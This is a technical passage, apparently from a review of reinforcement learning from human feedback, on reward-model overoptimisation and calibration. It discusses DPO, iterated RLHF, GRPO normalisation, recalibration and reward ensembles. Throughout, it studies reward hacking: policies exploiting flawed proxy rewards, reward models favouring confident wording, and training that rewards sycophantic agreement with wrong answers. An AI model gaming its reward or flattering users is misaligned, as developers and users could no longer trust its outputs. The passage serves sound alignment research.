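Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that no comparison covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%. In a small artificial task, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences absent from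 the training data.

Checking how accurately the implied rewards rank preference pairs would not have revealed the problem. For DPO and SLiC, this ranking accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Retraining the reward as the policy changes

If overoptimisation comes from unfamiliar outputs, collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs should help. Anthropic adopted this approach early. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that it did so because its reward models had too little data on high-scoring outputs and were poorly calibrated there.

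Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same throughout, the total gain is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The extra term is b d log k. A second round therefore adds 0.69bd, but a fourth adds only 0.29bd.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of the current policy's outputs for 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these comparisons, then used its scores to train a policy with 410 million parameters. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth.

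Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was reliable, but policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is a problem for the formula above, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped.

Some of the improvement may come from more data. A proxy trained on all four rounds has 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The models differ, so that threshold may not apply here, but a weak first proxy would make later rounds look especially useful.

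Iteration may also work less well with a fallible judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots. An experiment in which the gold score is correct by definition cannot detect this. If people consistently overrate a certain kind of answer, the new proxy will learn the same mistake from more of their comparisons of those answers.

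### Forecasting the gain in human ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses real human ratings to try to forecast the effect of optimisation before it starts. The method needs a sample of outputs, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings.

The forecast follows from the covariance rule for the tilted posterior. With t = 1/β, a weak tilt raises average quality by about t Cov(J, r), where J is the human rating and r is the proxy score. The KL divergence K is about t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score. Eliminating t gives the first term of

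gain ≈ a√K + cK, with a = √2 Cov(J, r)/σ

The second coefficient describes how the curve starts to bend:

c = E[(J − E[J])Z²] − ⅔ E[(J − E[J])Z] E[Z³]

Here Z is the proxy score minus its mean, divided by σ. The first part is positive if outputs with unusually high or low scores tend to be better than average, and the second corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. Since d is the square root of K, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with c in place of −b. Gao and colleagues fitted their coefficients to the results of optimisation, while Choi and colleagues calculate theirs in advance.

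The earlier example in which the proxy gives answer B an undeserved 1.1 shows the scope of such a forecast. Its coefficients are a = 0.42 and c = 0.03.

| Temperature | KL divergence | Forecast true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The forecast is excellent for weak optimisation but misses the later decline completely. Choi and colleagues say that the formula describes only weak optimisation, and that even a negative c indicates a slowing gain rather than a later decline.

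They tested the forecast on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Most tests used one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the others as the target, while a separate test used GPT-4o as the proxy. They calculated the coefficients from 30% of the outputs and compared the forecast with the result of tilting the other 70%. The forecast was more accurate than one from *a* alone, one that assumed no gain, or one based only on the raters' consistency. Estimating the calibration curve from the same ratings and applying the tilt to it worked about as well.

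These tests only covered KL divergences up to 0.10, about half the 0.19 that comes from choosing the better of two outputs. The main tests also tilted a single pool of outputs from many prompts, so some of the gain could come from favouring easier prompts. A policy can't do this because it has to answer the prompt it is given.

Choi and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, using three random seeds, and scored it with another reward model. The gain was about half what the ideal tilt would achieve at the same KL divergence. The experiment was small and used no human judges, but it suggests that calculations from the tilted posterior can overstate the benefit of real training.

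### Errors hidden by a good average

True reward can rise throughout training while a particular error becomes more common. The clearest measurement comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot has completed its instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer actually opened. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on the simulator's record of task completion, then tested both kinds on a physical robot.

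| Reward | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer would have looked good to a developer who watched only the success rate. It also looked accurate, scoring a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time before training.

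That figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure, and it hides how poorly Robometer handled the harder kind. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of failures. Most of the other failures achieved very little, and the overall figure implies that Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time.

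Shapira and colleagues' rule for how a trait spreads explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. Opening the wrong drawer could spread without scoring higher than success, because it scored far higher than doing almost nothing. Training therefore replaced feeble attempts with both outcomes.

Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions before training on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. They predicted that Robometer training would increase decoy stacking in only one of three cube arrangements. Decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. This is stronger evidence than explaining a result afterwards, though the policies are small, specialised and quite unlike language models. The argument applies to any policy that training moves towards an exponential tilt. To use it on a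 language model, developers would have to suspect a particular error and measure its scores separately.

### Confident wording

One such error in language models concerns how sure an answer sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and ended each with a random confidence score on a scale of 0 to 10, counting 7 to 10 as high and 0 to 3 as low. They tested a separate reward model, ArmoRM, and the rewards implied by Tulu-2-DPO, a model trained with DPO. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

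| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer, with no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Prefers the better answer when it has low confidence and the worse one has high | 41% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on two copies of the better answer | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers high confidence on two copies of the worse answer | 87% | 59% |

An ideal reward would favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. ArmoRM favoured high confidence on both, strongly enough to reverse the ranking of many answer pairs. Tulu-2-DPO had the same bias, but much weaker.

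A confidence bonus that hardly depends on quality acts like the length bonus described earlier, so training should make confident endings more common whether or not the answer is right. Leng and colleagues found this pattern in two pairs of public models. The models gave a range of confidence levels on multiple-choice questions before preference training, but gave high confidence for nearly all their answers afterwards.

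A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the reward caused the change, so the more useful evidence comes from altering the reward. The first correction, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on four versions of each pair, combining the better answer y₊ and the worse answer y₋ with high and low confidence. It minimises

−log σ(r(y₊, high) − r(y₊, low)) − log σ(r(y₋, low) − r(y₋, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer confidence on the better answer and doubt on the worse one.

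The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and adjusts that score r̂ to

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8. If it scores 1 point below, the same confidence subtracts 0.8.

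Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with both methods and tested them on six sets of questions. Both methods lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence compared with standard training, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither method needed correct answers as labels. These results are good evidence that the reward's bias contributed to the models' overconfidence.

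The corrected rewards are still not calibrated. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in s, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average gets the highest reward by claiming complete confidence. A reward based on the Brier score would favour stating the true probability. PPO-M compares only high confidence with low, so it doesn't teach a model when to state an intermediate confidence such as 6. PPO-C also compares Bradley-Terry scores from different prompts, which have no common zero point. It could therefore penalise justified confidence on an easy prompt where scores are generally low.

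### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Sycophancy should spread in the same way if a reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues give a formula for when this should happen, and Luo and colleagues note that best-of-n experiments on language models confirmed the direction it predicts. But best-of-n experiments cannot show how training affects the rest of a model's behaviour, such as its confidence on questions where no user has expressed an opinion.

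In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) looked for this side effect by training Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward. The model received +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. After 750 training steps, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose.

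| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The differences are in the expected direction but far too small to support the "collapse" in the title. A gap as large as that between the first and last rows would arise by chance 38% of the time. Sahoo acknowledges that the gap is not significant and suggests that the model resisted the training. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

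He also argues that the bad reward left lasting damage, but the figures provide no good evidence of it. His argument is that after a standard correction to the probabilities, the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. But the original model's ECE after the same correction was 0.060, worse than either.

Leng and colleagues make the stronger case because they started with a bias in existing reward models and showed that reducing it changed the trained policy. Sahoo's reward was wrong by construction, so his experiment tests only whether a flawed reward changes the trained policy, and it found no clear effect. Leng and colleagues measured the confidence a model states in words, which their rewards scored directly, while Sahoo measured the probabilities behind the model's choices on questions his reward never scored.

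## Does training need calibrated scores, or only a correct ranking?

Calibration seems unnecessary for best-of-n, because applying any increasing function to the scores leaves its choice unchanged. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. As β approaches zero, the tilted posterior also comes to depend only on the ranking, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. These results suggest that developers should improve the ranking and ignore the scores' exact values.

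The argument is weaker at the temperatures that training uses. In the example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the proxy scores them 0, 0.98 and 1. The ranking is still correct, so best-of-n works as well as before. But at β = 0.1, the tilted posterior gives B 71% of the probability and C only 29%, so the average true reward is 0.64 instead of 0.99. Lowering β to 0.004 would bring C back to 98%. However, β is usually the same for every prompt, and at 0.004 an undeserved score lead of 0.1 on another prompt would multiply an output's relative probability by about 70 billion.

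### What each method uses

| Method | What it uses | Changes to a prompt's scores that have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order of the scores | Any increasing function |
| KL-regularised training | Differences between scores, relative to β | Adding a constant |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Differences from the group's average | Adding a constant |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | Differences from the group's average, relative to the group's spread | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one |

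GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If half of a group scores 0.02 and the other half 0.03, the average is 0.025 and σ is 0.005. The advantages are then −1 and +1, exactly as they would be for scores of 0 and 1.

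A common variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.02 and 0.03 then give advantages of ±0.005, a hundredth of the ±0.5 that scores of 0 and 1 would give. Another method, RLOO, compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

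*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores keeps only the sign of their difference. GRPO then uses only the ranking. In larger groups, the spacing between scores still matters. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 give advantages of about −0.8, −0.6, −0.3 and 1.7, so training reinforces only the best answer. Scores of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 have the same order but give about −1.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, so training reinforces the top three. Miscalibration that changes the spacing can therefore change which answers GRPO reinforces, even when the ranking is correct.

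Developers can easily overlook the loss of scale. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward could account for most of the difference in reward between attempts, and the division scaled that difference up to full size. Changing the extra reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference. The scaled-up advantages reached about 7 to 9 at every setting, and training collapsed each time.

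### What the division does to the temperature

GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, σ, then applies the KL penalty separately. This changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying the penalty coefficient, β, by σ. At β = 0.1, the effective β is 0.05 for a prompt with σ = 0.5 and 0.0005 for one with σ = 0.005. The optimisation is therefore strongest, relative to the original scores, on the prompts where those scores differ least.

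σ also changes as the policy changes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's expected update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. Subtracting the group's average does not cause this problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of σ as the one difference between these methods that changes the objective. For a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that dividing by σ shifts the probabilities training settles on by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predictions.

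Pass-or-fail rewards have the same problem across prompts. If half of the answers to a prompt pass, the standard deviation σ is 0.5, but if only 1% pass, it is about 0.1. Dividing by σ therefore gives the same difference in reward about five times as much weight on the harder prompt.

For a calibrated reward, the division discards useful information. Scores of 0.02 and 0.03 mean that nearly all answers with those scores are wrong, so choosing between them hardly matters. After the division, training treats the difference as if it separated right answers from wrong ones. If the scores are noisy, much of the difference that the division amplifies may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

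In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Leaving out the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured diversity. Across all three rewards, leaving out the division improved eight of nine quality measures. As they expected, the division made little difference on maths problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, because those rewards contain no noise to amplify.

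Leaving out the division can also cause trouble when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Removing the division cut the share of outputs with the right format from 76% to zero, averaged over five runs, but lowered task accuracy by only about one point. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which raised both accuracy and the share of outputs with the right format.

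### An honest forecast that loses

Dividing by σ can mislead training even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose a model forecasts events, and its reward is the negative of its Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Honest forecasts earn the best expected reward, so if an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 0.7.

Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, for an event with a 70% chance of happening. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.08 higher if the event happens, and the 0.7 forecast scores 0.32 higher if it doesn't. On average, the 0.7 forecast is ahead by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. With the division, the higher-scoring forecast gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the margin. The 0.9 forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

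*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds this bias in GRPO and reports that predictions stay calibrated without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) finds the same in a controlled comparison on GLM-4.5-Air, for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The division made both scores steadily worse during training but hardly affected how often the model's top prediction was right, so most of the damage was to calibration.

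Here a single reward ranks the forecasts by luck as well as quality, and the average reward is correct only because of the size of the differences between rewards. The same problem arises with any reward that is correct on average but noisy from one scoring to the next.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Without the division, small differences between scores make training slow. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a policy's outputs receive for the same prompt. By the covariance rule for the tilted posterior, a small increase in 1/β raises the average proxy reward at a rate equal to this variance. For training by gradient steps, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts.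 Making V 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

Moving all the scores closer together keeps their ranking but reduces V. For any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly if it scores one good output far above the rest. Razin and colleagues prove this comparison for an idealised policy with a separate adjustable number for each output.

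They also tested it on Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranked the answers. All the rewards had the same overall scale, so the table shows how far apart each reward's scores were for answers to the same prompt.

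| Reward | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% |

The reward that ranked outputs perfectly but had the smallest variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative sign means little, because the comparison covered only a few rewards and the researchers had deliberately designed one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of accuracy and variance correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

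This is good evidence that a correct ranking isn't enough, but not that training needs calibrated scores. The true reward is perfectly calibrated by definition, yet at least one proxy improved the policy faster during the first couple of passes. Exaggerating the differences between scores speeds up training much as lowering the temperature does. Over longer runs, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given level of true reward at a smaller KL divergence.

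A developer could try to speed up training with a slow reward by multiplying all its scores. Razin and colleagues report that this did not change the pattern in preliminary tests, and they warn that it also amplifies noise in the estimated gradients. High variance is not enough by itself, either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

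### Two verifiers with equal best-of-n gains

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) show in *SWE-RM* that verifiers that look equally good under best-of-n can behave differently when used as rewards in training. Their verifiers judge attempts at software tasks without running any tests. A verifier reads the whole attempt and answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

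| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-n | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance that a successful attempt outscores a failed one | 9.5 points higher than B | 9.5 points lower than A |
| Expected calibration error | About a third of B's | About three times A's |
| Successes to failures in training data | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Source of training data | Several models and datasets | One outside model, one dataset |
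| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Best-of-n gains were clearly a poor guide to training. But B also ranked attempts less accurately, so its miscalibration may not have caused the collapse. Best-of-n works as long as a successful attempt ranks first, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts it samples. B's poorer ranking below the top could therefore explain the result even if only ranking matters.

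A later comparison also fails to isolate the effect of calibration. Policies trained with another poorly calibrated verifier scored 21.0% on a multilingual set of programming tasks, compared with 33.0% for policies trained with the final SWE-RM verifier. But the poorly calibrated verifier also ranked attempts less accurately, and it had been trained on 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000.

Such confounding is hard to avoid when researchers compare reward models that were trained differently, because better-calibrated reward models also tend to be more accurate, as Thies and colleagues found. Shum and colleagues got a closer match in another experiment by varying only the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. On attempts by one model, verifiers trained with 1-to-1 and 1-to-8 ratios had almost the same ranking accuracy, 78.2% and 77.8%, but ECEs of 0.132 and 0.349. Their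 best-of-n results were 60.8% and 60.2%. Training a policy on each verifier would have been a much better test of calibration. An even better test would be to train a policy twice, once on a verifier's original scores and once on the same scores recalibrated with an increasing function, because the ranking would then be identical.

### Does calibration remove bias from the gradient?

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why calibration should help. Let c be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, let r be the verifier's score, and let ∇log π be the change in the model's parameters that makes the attempt more likely. Training on the score follows the average of r ∇log π, but ideally it would follow the average of c ∇log π. They argue that the two averages are equal if the score is calibrated, so any bias in the update comes from miscalibration.

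Calibration removes only part of the bias. If g(r) is the actual success rate among attempts with score r, the difference between the two updates is

E[(r − c) ∇log π] = E[(r − g(r)) ∇log π] + E[(g(r) − c) ∇log π]

For a calibrated score, r = g(r), so the first average on the right is zero. The other average can still be nonzero when successful and failed attempts share a score, so calibration cannot compensate for a score's failure to separate good outputs from bad ones.

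Miscalibration doesn't always bias the update either, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the expected update unchanged. Shum and colleagues are also wrong that miscalibration always makes the gradient estimates more variable. Halving every calibrated score would make the scores miscalibrated but cut the variance to a quarter.

The derivation uses raw rewards, but the main training runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO whose standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation. If the runs kept that step, even a large error in the overall scale of the scores would have cancelled within each group, so only errors in ranking or spacing could have caused the collapse.

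### A calibrated judge in training

Agnihotri and Kapoor come closer to a fair comparison, using the two judges described earlier, an ordinary language model and a version of it trained for general decision-making. They fitted a two-parameter conversion for each judge on 1,024 labelled answers and kept it fixed. They used each judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, with eight answers per problem and β = 0.001. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the scores mattered.

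They also recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers sampled during a run was correct. This gives a rare measurement of calibration on the policy's own outputs as the policy changes during training.

| Reward | ECE during training | Ranking accuracy during training | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 94.3% | 75.5% |
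| Decision-trained judge | 0.074 | 95.6% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision-trained judge had about half the calibration error of the other judge, and its policy almost matched the one trained on the answer key. Random rewards gave little improvement, so the gains cannot be a general effect of training a Qwen model. But the comparison between the two judges is unresolved, because the 1.3-point difference between their policies has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.16), and testing one saved model twice gave results almost a point apart. The study is a preprint from the company that built the decision-trained judge. It used one training run per reward, and its authors claim no difference between the two policies.

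Even a clear difference would not show that calibration caused it, because the decision-trained judge also ranked answers better. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy on either judge's unconverted scores.

They attribute the small difference between the policies to the lack of contrast in most groups. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could change little. The type of calibration error probably matters too. On average, the decision-trained judge scored answers about 0.05 too low, and the ordinary judge about 0.11 too low. Subtracting the group's average score removes any part of this error that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

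Calibration was worse on hard problems. In another experiment, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had originally solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision-trained judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy trained with this judge reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.17). Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the lower score to the judge's overconfidence, since the conversion had been based on answers of mixed difficulty.

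The small gap between the scores of right and wrong answers matters more than the average overconfidence. The judge still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, but correct answers scored 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32 where the answer key would give a gap of 1. When rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, a smaller gap means weaker updates, which fits Razin and colleagues' theory and the slower learning in this run. Miscalibration caused only part of the reduction, because the reward also included partial credit for correct steps, which by a rough calculation accounts for about half of the 0.41.

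## How can the damage from a miscalibrated reward be limited?

Developers can change the scores before training uses them, or change the optimiser so that it relies on the scores less. Methods that change the scores include corrections for known verifier error rates, the log-sigmoid transformation, shrinkage and the two standard methods of recalibration.

### Rescaling the scores

*Platt scaling* converts a raw score s into a probability σ(as + b), where a and b are the values that make a set of labels most probable. Because the method fits only two numbers, a hundred labels may be enough, but it assumes that the calibration curve is S-shaped.

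*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the curve relating score to true reward never falls. It sorts the labelled outputs by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower average true reward than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns them their combined average. It needs more labels than Platt scaling because it estimates each step of the curve separately.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot put a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one. In the example where answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the faulty proxy scores them 0, 1.1 and 1. Platt scaling keeps B on top, so the average true reward still approaches 0.5 as β falls. Isotonic regression gives B and C the same score, which is 0.625 if the labels come from the reference policy, where B is three times as common as C. A third option is to drop the requirement that the curve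 rise, and replace each score with the average true reward observed at that score.

| Temperature | True reward, original proxy | After isotonic regression | After unrestricted recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| β close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

Isotonic regression stops the decline but can't recover the ranking. Unrestricted recalibration fully corrects the scores here, but only because each output has its own score. If good and bad outputs share a score, no function of the score can separate them. An unrestricted curve also fits the noise in its labels, so a few labels that are too high by chance can create a false peak and lead training to favour outputs with that score.

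The choice of which outputs to label matters at least as much as the method. Output e in Wahi's example, which proxy A overscores by 0.9, makes up one in 200 of the reference policy's outputs, so a developer who labels outputs at random needs about 10,000 labels to get 50 for e. If the developer labels only the winners of best-of-100, about 127 labels are enough, because e wins whenever it is among the 100 draws, which happens 39% of the time. The developer still has to generate 12,700 outputs, but generating text is usually much cheaper than judging it. Choosing outputs by score doesn't distort the calibration curve, because the curve is a separate average at each score.

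Training can also change the mix of outputs at a given score, which makes even a well-measured curve out of date. A change in the prompts can do the same, as it did for Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge on hard problems. Labels therefore have to be collected on new outputs as the policy changes, which is the expensive part.

### Reweighting old preferences

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid that expense by reusing the original labels. A reward model normally learns from pairs of outputs that the reference policy π₀ wrote. They retrain it on the same pairs but weight each pair by

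w = π(y₊) π(y₋) / (π₀(y₊) π₀(y₋))

where π is the current policy, y₊ is the preferred output and y₋ the other one. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write the first and half as likely to write the second, the pair counts five times. On average, the weighted data then look as if the current policy had written them.

The method assumes that the developer knows the probability π₀ gave to every labelled output and that the labels are right. It helps most when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere, because the weights make training prioritise accuracy where it matters. With unlimited data, a model that could fit those preferences everywhere would not need the weights.

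Ackermann and colleagues trained policies in two or three stages. After each stage, they retrained the reward model and made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, because they expected the new reward model to be accurate near that policy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge. On a summarisation task, with a one-billion-parameter policy and three random seeds, three stages raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were smaller, at about 3 points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

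A further experiment, with one seed, separates the ingredients:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, restarting the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| Standard, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference, which changes the optimiser but not the reward model. The weights can have contributed little, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. That turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Exponents up to thirty times as large gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. Their main ablations omit the obvious control, a reward model retrained with equal weights. So the experiments support training in stages much better than the reweighting.

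With full weights, a few pairs would get nearly all the weight if the policy had moved far, and the theoretical bound on the reward model's error would grow in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting also cannot give influence to outputs that appear in no labelled pair. If labellers overrate a certain kind of answer, reweighting may strengthen the mistake, because the policy has learned to write more answers of that kind.

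*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and updates the reward model throughout training without human labels. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations. After each training step, it is trained to prefer the output it scored highest for a prompt over the one it scored lowest. The paper reports that this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%, with little extra computation. But the reward model supplies its own labels, so if it scores a bad output highest, the update strengthens that error. The method also includes a term that widens the gaps between scores, much as a lower β would.

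### Ensembles

If several reward models score the same output very differently, at least some of them must be wrong. An *ensemble* uses this as a warning. The developer trains, say, five reward models with different random seeds and combines their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or a *lower confidence bound*:

r(y) = mean score − c × standard deviation of the scores

The number c sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output.

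Averaging several reward models helps because their independent errors partly cancel. If a single model has Gaussian errors with variance σ², its average error under the tilted posterior is σ²/β, which is 0.9 when σ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Averaging five models with independent errors divides the variance by five and lowers the average error to 0.18. If half of the variance comes from an error that all five share, the average error is still 0.54, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.45.

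Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. Under best-of-n, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising disagreement between its reward models almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

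Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining runs than when only the final training differed. This fits the arithmetic above, since members with less in common should share fewer errors. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes.

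Penalising disagreement among reward models can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose five models all give 0.9 to a long, empty answer worth 0.4. They give a good answer, worth 0.8, scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The empty answer leads by 0.1 if the scores are averaged, and by 0.3 if only the minimum score counts. The models agree about the empty answer because they learned the same bias from the same preference data.

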